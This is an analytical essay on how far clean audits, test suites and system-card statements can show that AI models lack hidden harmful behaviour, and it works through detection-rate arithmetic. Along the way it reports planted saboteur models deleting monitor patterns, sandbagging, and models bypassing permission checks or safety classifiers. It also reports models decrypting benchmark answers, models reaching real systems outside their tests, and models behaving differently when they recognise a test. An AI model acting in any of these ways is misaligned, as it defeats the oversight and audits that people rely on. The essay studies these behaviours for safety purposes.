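Anthropic uses Claude models to write research code and to help test their successors, so a model that sabotaged this work could do serious damage. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the company's audits would detect such a model. They started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal projects and trained three variants to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data or breaking code. The study also included two benign models,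 the starting version and a variant trained on documents derived from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave.

Petri ran on all five models with the settings used in a real audit and produced about 2,100 test conversations. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models. A figure just below 50% would be a poor basis for an absence claim. The researchers note that in a real audit someone would have followed up some of the warning signs in the benign models.

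The automated part of the audit exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of single conversations almost always described the sabotage correctly. In one conversation, a saboteur had to repair a crashing program that monitors AI models for deception, and it stopped the crashes by deleting the patterns the program searched for. But the overall report left out such examples for two of the saboteurs, and their average scores were no worse than those of the benign models, which also misbehaved in various erratic ways.

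Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. Reading at random would have been much less effective. If 1% of conversations contained sabotage, someone who read 50 at random would have a 61% chance of seeing no sabotage.

### From detections to a detection rate

The exact formula for zero events also applies to an audit's misses. If an audit finds all of *n* independent planted behaviours, its detection rate has this 95% lower limit:

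lower limit = 0.05^(1/*n*)

For three detections in three, this gives 37%. To support a detection rate of 95%, auditors would have to find 59 planted behaviours in 59 models, or 92 in 93 if they missed one.

Suppose that before the audit, the probability that a model has a hidden behaviour of this kind is 10%, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit with a detection rate of *d*, the probability is

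0.1 × (1 - *d*) ÷ (0.1 × (1 - *d*) + 0.9)

| Planted behaviours found | Lower limit on the detection rate | Probability of a hidden behaviour after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1.7% | 9.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 37% | 6.6% |
| 14 of 14 | 81% | 2.1% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% | 0.6% |
| 299 of 299 | 99% | 0.1% |

The first row corresponds to the automated agent's result for the saboteurs, and the second to the result with Bowman's help. The third shows the claim that a perfect record on AuditBench's 14 behaviours would support. The benchmark has 896 runs for each tool, but repeated runs on the same 14 behaviours provide little evidence about any other behaviour.

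These figures are cautious because they use the lowest detection rate consistent with the data. If every detection rate is given equal weight at the start, then after three detections in three the audit would be expected to miss the next saboteur 20% of the time. A clean audit would then lower the probability that a model is a saboteur from 10% to 2.2%. The difference between 2.2% and 6.6% comes entirely from the starting assumptions about detection rates, which matter this much because three models provide so little information.

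The assumption of no false alarms also rests on little evidence. Only two benign models were audited, and the fact that both passed is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 78%. If the rate were 30%, both would still pass about half the time. A clean audit would then lower the probability that the behaviour is present only from 10% to 9.1% at a detection rate of 37%, because many benign models would fail the audit too. At a detection rate of 95%, the probability would still fall to 0.8%.

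The five correct answers together are better evidence than the two separate limits suggest. An auditor who flagged each model at random with the same probability would classify all five correctly at most 3.5% of the time. The audit could almost certainly tell these saboteurs from these benign models to some extent, but nobody can say how well.

An auditor can find most planted flaws and still raise many false alarms. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), researchers planted flaws in 32 models that make medical predictions, and an AI auditor found the flaws in 96% of runs. But when the researchers checked the other problems it reported against the model, many were unsupported. An auditor that raises false alarms about nearly every model will seldom report that a model has no flaws.

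### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

The calculation assumes that the planted behaviours are a random sample of the behaviours auditors worry about, but no one has such a sample. The three saboteurs started from the same model and had similar training, so strictly the 37% applies only to overt saboteurs made in this way and audited by the same person with the same tools.

The way researchers plant a behaviour strongly affects how easily others can find it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless behaviours in two small models. One behaviour was mentioning submarines in conversations about the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same planted behaviour showed it about equally often. They then applied an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer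 questions about another model's internal activity.

On average, investigators using the oracle identified the behaviour in 41.1% of tests. The success rate was only 10.8% when the researchers had worked the behaviour into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a natural behaviour would arise. The behaviour and how often it appears are the same in both cases. If these figures are taken as detection rates, with no false alarms, a clean result lowers a 10% probability that the behaviour is present to 6.1% in the first case and 9.0% in the second. The models have only about a billion parameters, and the gap may differ in larger ones.

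Crude training can also make a behaviour harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 published models with a planted rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. Planting the rule had reduced the quality of the models' ordinary conversation by about 14%. When they planted the same rules with a gentler method, conversation improved. The logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activity into words, also revealed the rule better in the models that regained the most general ability. A detection rate from damaged models could therefore be too low as well as too high.

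Sometimes a model rarely shows the behaviour planted in it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, checked 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, which is smaller than the Llama model used in the main benchmark. They decided in advance that a model would pass only if it showed its behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unaltered Qwen. Seven of the 13 passed. An auditor who found those seven behaviours and none of the others would score 54%, although the six misses might be due more to the models than to the audit.

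Confession is also an unreliable test for planted behaviours. Anthropic's summary of AuditBench reports that models trained on documents confessed in response to more than half of the test prompts before the researchers used KTO to train them not to, and to fewer than 2% afterwards. But such concealment can be shallow. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, trained fresh copies of the original Llama model to imitate AuditBench models' answers to everyday requests. When questioned directly, the AuditBench models confessed 22% of the time on average, and the copies up to 65%. Copies of the KTO models confessed much less.

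Some confessions are also false. Prasanna and colleagues put the same questions to a copy of a model with no planted behaviour. At its worst point in training, 16.5% of its answers matched a wish to make users emotionally attached, and the same share matched a habit of self-promotion. For each of the other 12 behaviours, the share never exceeded 1.5%. An auditor who relies on confessions therefore needs a separate false-alarm rate for each behaviour.

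Planted behaviours can also be brittle. A short round of further training on ordinary conversations may erase one, so an audit method that retrains the model can destroy the behaviour it is meant to reveal. If the retrained model then reports the behaviour, it is describing something it no longer does, and counting that report as a detection makes the method look more effective than it is.

Natural aims may also be less obvious than the planted ones. All three saboteurs sometimes did openly destructive things, and one conversation contained an explicit reference to a hidden goal. Treutlein and colleagues expect it to be much harder to catch a model whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes, or one that behaves well whenever it can tell it is being audited. In a 2025 game about sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability, auditors at first classified only one of five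 models correctly, which is worse than guessing would do on average (Jordan and Joseph, *auditing games for sandbagging paper*).

Auditors' expectations can also affect what they find. In the 2025 game and in AuditBench, every model had something to find, and the auditors knew it. A person who has audited 30 ordinary models without finding anything may stop sooner or explain away an odd answer. Automated auditors can be affected too, since *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that the behaviour they elicit can depend on the context they have been given. A company could measure the detection rate under normal conditions by secretly including models with planted behaviours in its routine audits, as physicists do with fake events in their data.

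A more direct check is to test a method on natural behaviours that other researchers have already found. Kane and colleagues did this with a method that trains a small part of a model on examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour in some contexts should learn it with less training. After the method worked on all seven AuditBench models that had passed their check, they applied it to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. Training 5% of the adjustable parameters produced 64% as much of this behaviour as training all of them. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and recommendations of hard drugs, which an earlier large search had not found in the model.

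This is encouraging evidence that a method tested on planted behaviours can also work on a natural one. But the auditor has to suspect the right behaviour in advance. The natural cases were also ones that people had already found, so a detection rate based on them leaves out behaviours that nobody has found yet.

### The developers' defence

The researchers who build these models admit most of the weaknesses. Anthropic compares its auditing game to the capture-the-flag contests that computer security experts use for practice, and warns against drawing strong conclusions from the results of four teams. It argues that auditors need cases with a known answer, because otherwise nobody can tell a good audit from a bad one. It hopes that a mature version of the method could support positive assurances about a model.

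Sheshadri and colleagues answer the objection about training methods by using several of them. Since nobody knows which planted models most resemble future natural cases, they want auditors to test each tool on many kinds of planted model and to stay uncertain about the rest. This is reasonable, but it produces a range of detection rates instead of one. A cautious auditor would have to use a figure near the bottom of the range, 22% in AuditBench. At that detection rate, a clean audit lowers a 10% probability that the behaviour is present only to 8%.

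The defence of the saboteur audit is that an easy test should come first. Treutlein and colleagues conclude only that their audit would probably detect a current Claude model that was *overtly* trying to sabotage Anthropic. They point out that the audit caught even models that rarely committed blatant sabotage, with a rate below 1% in one set of coding tasks. They also think the result did not depend on confessions, because Bowman found destructive actions by all three saboteurs.

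Failing an easy test is informative even if planted behaviours are unrepresentative, because an audit that misses open sabotage has little chance of catching subtle sabotage. Passing one provides little evidence about harder cases. The automated agent missed open sabotage by two of the three saboteurs, and Anthropic's researchers concluded that their audits still need a person to read the conversations.

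## Absence claims about released models

When AI developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, which describes how they tested the model and what they found. Some also publish risk reports, which argue that the danger from their models is acceptably low. Outsiders can rarely repeat the tests, so when a developer reports finding nothing, they depend on the wording of the report and the numbers given with it.

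### From "did not find" to "very unlikely"

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 appeared in September, two months before version 5.2. (Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is only for vetted users.) It contains several absence claims, as do Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August. They differ in what they assert:

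| Subject | Wording | What the claim is about |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, use inside the company | "did not find any instances of sandbagging" | What monitoring turned up |
| Fable 5.1, ways around its safeguards | "have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" | What testers turned up |
| Opus 5.5, cyberattacks | "no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities" | What the model can do, as far as tests show |
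| Models in the August report | "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" | What the models are like |

The statements in the top two rows are true even if the search was poor, but the bottom row's claim about harmful aims that would affect a model's behaviour across many situations could be false even after a flawless search. Readers need the detection rate to judge how well the first kind of claim supports the second.

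For sandbagging, that rate could be low, because deliberate failure can look like real inability. In the same card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at completing covert side tasks undetected, and calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A clean result for Mythos 5.1 may therefore be weaker evidence of absence than the same result for an older model.

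Anthropic's monitoring found that in fewer than 0.01% of completions, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or started helper agents with such checks disabled. The card's summary doesn't give the number of completions monitored. If there were a million, and the monitoring would have caught every case of sandbagging, finding none would limit the rate of sandbagging to about 3 per million. If it would have caught only 1% of cases, the limit would be about 300 per million, which is higher than the rate of the misbehaviour Anthropic did find (under 100 per million).

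OpenAI does give a number of trials for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as an earlier model, Sol. How strongly this supports a real difference depends on the number of flags. Counts of 10 and 20 could easily differ by chance (p = 0.10), but counts of 100 and 200 could not.

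OpenAI also acknowledges in Astra's system card that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which may make its misbehaviour harder to detect. Half as many flags could therefore reflect half as much misbehaviour, half the detection rate, or some of both. Testing the monitor on known cases of misbehaviour from each model would help to separate these explanations.

Overall ratings are even harder to interpret because they have no numbers, so nobody can check them the way they can check a limit of 1 in 1,000. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk is still "low" for the newer version, but complains that such ratings depend on "vibes".

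Outside reviewers can test the reasoning if they see enough of the evidence. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, received an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, along with other materials. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly, but wanted more analysis in places. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), saw less evidence for the August report. They describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on the report itself. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review, but made no redactions. Reviewers who see only a developer's report can find gaps in its argument, but they cannot find incidents that the developer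 missed.

### Test suites and missing denominators

Much of the evidence about harmful answers comes from fixed lists of prompts. Kaur examined eight widely used test suites and calculated how often a model with a given rate of harmful answers would pass without producing any. The same formula gives the following figures for four of them:

| Suite | Prompts | No harm seen, true rate 1 in 100 | True rate 1 in 1,000 | True rate 1 in 10,000 |
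|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4.3% | 73.1% | 96.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8% | 67.0% | 96.1% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% |
| SafetyBench (a Chinese subset) | 2,100 | under 0.1% | 12.2% | 81.1% |

A model that answers 1 in 1,000 prompts harmfully would give no harmful answers on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts 73% of the time. Testers would need about 3,000 independent prompts to bring that figure below 5%, and none of the eight suites is that large. If the rate is 1 in 100, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. Finding no harmful answers on these suites is therefore reasonable evidence against common harms but very weak evidence against rare ones.

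SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and XSTest, another of the eight, has 250 safe prompts that measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. More items of either kind would still not bound the rate of harmful answers. Kaur includes both because people cite them to support the same kind of claim about releasing a model.

Showing that a new model is safer than an old one takes even more prompts. If the rate of harmful answers falls from 1% to 0.5%, the eight suites have 15% to 59% power to detect the improvement. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700 prompts per model to reach 80% power.

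Kaur also compares a clean result with a single failure, and finds that what each one shows depends on how common the harm is. If testers are deciding between rates of 1% and 0.5%, one harmful answer in 520 prompts favours the lower rate by almost 7 to 1, because a rate of 1% would produce about five. If they are deciding between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result favours the higher rate, but only by about 1.5 to 1. A single failure that others can reproduce does, however, refute the claim that the model cannot produce such an answer.

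For the rarest harms, testing with longer lists of prompts is no longer practical. Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as the most that testers can manage. If a high-risk model misbehaves on fewer than about 1.4 in 100,000 prompts, and an acceptable model misbehaves half as often, even a clean result on all 100,000 would cut the odds that the model is high-risk by less than half. Kaur wants developers to declare when a harm may be this rare and to name the other evidence they rely on.

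A reader can do these calculations only if the developer publishes the counts. Across nine public disclosures about leading models, Kaur found only one outcome for which the developer gave the exact numbers of both harmful results and trials. None of the nine reported how strongly the trials depended on each other.

The model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, shows why the unit of counting matters. Anthropic reported that on 4 of 328 prompts, the model's response was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce such a response. The rate that matters to users is the share of answers that are harmful. The testers sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but the card does not give the number of harmful answers. For one of the four prompts, about half of the answers were harmful. If each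 of the other three had between one and five harmful answers, the rate per answer was between 0.3% and 1.1%.

Kaur also compared two of the suites with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. A clean result on these suites may therefore not carry over to ordinary use. The comparison does not show that the suites are unlike real attacks, since Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks.

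### Models that recognise a test

Even a large and realistic set of tests can mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes an overt example. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web, and in some cases Opus 4.6 identified the test and decrypted the answers.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used an investigator with interpretability tools to look for signs of this in the model's internal activity during automated audits. A judge scored each conversation from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the readings connected awareness of the test to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports from the system card that 43% of the conversations scored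 at least 6, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, all earlier models.

The post mainly criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in the model's behaviour when it recognises a test. Without one, readers can't tell whether a clean audit is too favourable because the model behaves better under test, or too harsh because it behaves worse.

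There is some evidence that models behave better when they recognise a test, but it is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, described there as very tentative, that gave models a task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same sentence, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* quotes researchers at Google DeepMind who found that Gemini did not reliably behave better when it recognised a scenario as artificial, and that it took more unethical actions if it treated the scenario as a puzzle or a hacking contest.

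How much this weakens a clean result depends on which tests the model recognises. If it recognises a random 43% of 520 tests and always behaves well in those, the other 296 still count as evidence, and the upper limit on its misbehaviour rate rises only from 0.57% to 1.0%. If it instead recognises every test and misbehaves about a fifth as often as in real use, roughly the ratio in the shortcut experiment, the limit for real use is about 2.8%.

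The worst case is a model that recognises every test for serious damage. Scenarios in which a model could do such damage are hard to stage convincingly, so they may look artificial more often than routine requests do. If the model behaves well in all the scenarios it recognises, the tests put no upper limit on the risk of serious damage, and neither adding more of them nor passing any number of ordinary tests would change that.

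Internal readings can improve on this because they catch recognition that the model does not put into words. Auditors could report results separately for conversations with and without signs of recognition. An absence claim based on the conversations without them would carry over to real use more easily, but it would rest on fewer trials. It would also depend on how often the readings miss recognition. Because a low score from the judge is itself a null result, auditors would need positive controls to measure that miss rate.

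### The argument from inability

A developer can avoid some of these problems by arguing that a model lacks an ability rather than a motive. A harmful motive may stay hidden until the right occasion, but testers can ask the model to use an ability and reward the model when it succeeds.

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025) that a model needs both stealth and situational awareness to do severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Stealth is the ability to reason about oversight and get around it, and situational awareness is a model's ability to reason about itself and the setting it operates in. They built five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and found no worrying level of either in the leading models of the time. They concluded that a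 model that fails these tests is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming in real use.

This is an absence claim about an ability, with the tests' pass marks as its limit. It depends on several assumptions:

- Severe harm by scheming really does require these abilities.
- The tests are no harder than scheming in real use would be.
- The model tries to pass them.
- It does not gain the abilities later, for example through further training or better tools.

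The second assumption makes the argument stronger than an ordinary clean audit, because a model that cannot evade a simple monitor in a test is unlikely to evade a better one in use. The third assumption is the most problematic, because a model needs situational awareness to fail a test of situational awareness on purpose. It has to know that it is in a test and that failing would serve its aims. We would therefore expect failure both from a model without the ability and from a model with a lot of it. Deliberate failure is a far-fetched explanation for a weak model, since every earlier version would have had to hide the skill too, but it is less far-fetched for a strong model.

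For the same reason, the argument holds only for a short time. By September 2026, Anthropic was describing Mythos 5.1 as one of the best models it had tested at completing covert tasks undetected. Anthropic's claims have also become more cautious. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 has a section headed "Inability to undermine the alignment assessment", which relies partly on the model's limited reliability on complex tasks. The corresponding claim in the August risk report is that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Anthropic also lists the possibility that these capabilities are stronger than it believes as a limitation of its case.

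Much of the August report depends on that claim, because Anthropic treats the lack of observed misalignment as evidence that there is none. Suppose that the prior probability of hidden misalignment is 10%, and that an audit catches 95% of misaligned models that cannot hide their misalignment and none of those that can. A clean audit then lowers the probability to 1.1% if 5% of misaligned models can hide it, but only to 5.5% if half can. The relevant share is among *misaligned* models, and it may be higher than the share among models in general if training tends to catch those that hide misalignment poorly.

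### One claim, rewritten

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did in a test.

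The search had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts. One stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan identified all four incidents again and "found no other cases of similar or worse severity".

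As absence claims about AI models go, this one is well documented. It names an event and the number of records, and the four known incidents served as positive controls. A bounded version would need a few more items:

| Part of the claim | Bounded version | Published with the original claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Unauthorised access by a Claude model to a third party's real systems, at least as severe as in the four known incidents | Yes, but **no scale of severity** |
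| Limit | Fewer than five incidents beyond those four | **Missing** |
| Population of inputs | About 481 million transcripts from security testing, other evaluations, training environments and other logs | In outline, but **no full list or cut-off date** |
| Detection rate | At least 47% | **Missing**; four of four known incidents is the only basis for a figure |
| Error level | At most 10%, or 5% for each of the two limits | **Missing** |
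| Expiry | When more transcripts with internet access turn up; no coverage of later models or tests | **Missing** |

The limit follows from the detection rate. If there were *k* further incidents and the scan detected each with probability *d*, it would miss them all with probability (1 - *d*)ᵏ. A clean scan excludes any *k* for which this is 5% or less:

| Detection rate | Number of further incidents that a clean scan excludes |
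|---|---|
| 10% | 29 or more |
| 47% | 5 or more |
| 90% | 2 or more |
| 95% | 1 or more |

To justify the word "no" in its statement, Anthropic would thus need a scan with a detection rate of at least 95%. Four successes in four support a rate of only 47%, and even that is generous, because all four incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner and Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the scan. The scan might have had almost no chance of detecting a different kind of incident, such as one that left no web address in the transcript.

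Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would hardly help. If reviewers read 3,000 of them and found no incidents, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on the share with an incident, which is still about 470,000 transcripts. Anthropic would learn more by hiding realistic fake incidents of many kinds among the transcripts, as the LZ physicists do with the fake events, called salt, that they add to their data.

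The population searched matters as much as the detection rate. A month before Anthropic published its result, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported other incidents. It had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately enabled and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic had stated that its September assessment did not cover these runs, but a reader who saw only the words "no other cases" would not have known about the incidents.

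The 43 runs also show that a few clean trials are weak evidence of absence. Such actions occurred in 21% of the runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 36%. At a rate of 21%, a tester who stopped after five runs would have had a 31% chance of seeing none.

The bounded version also covers only the past. Anthropic cannot use it to predict what Mythos 5.2 will do in next year's tests, because both the model and the tests will have changed. A claim about future use would have to expire at the first new model version, change in safeguards or new kind of access. Continued monitoring can then support a new claim. OpenAI, for example, now monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, but claims based on that monitoring will also need a detection rate.
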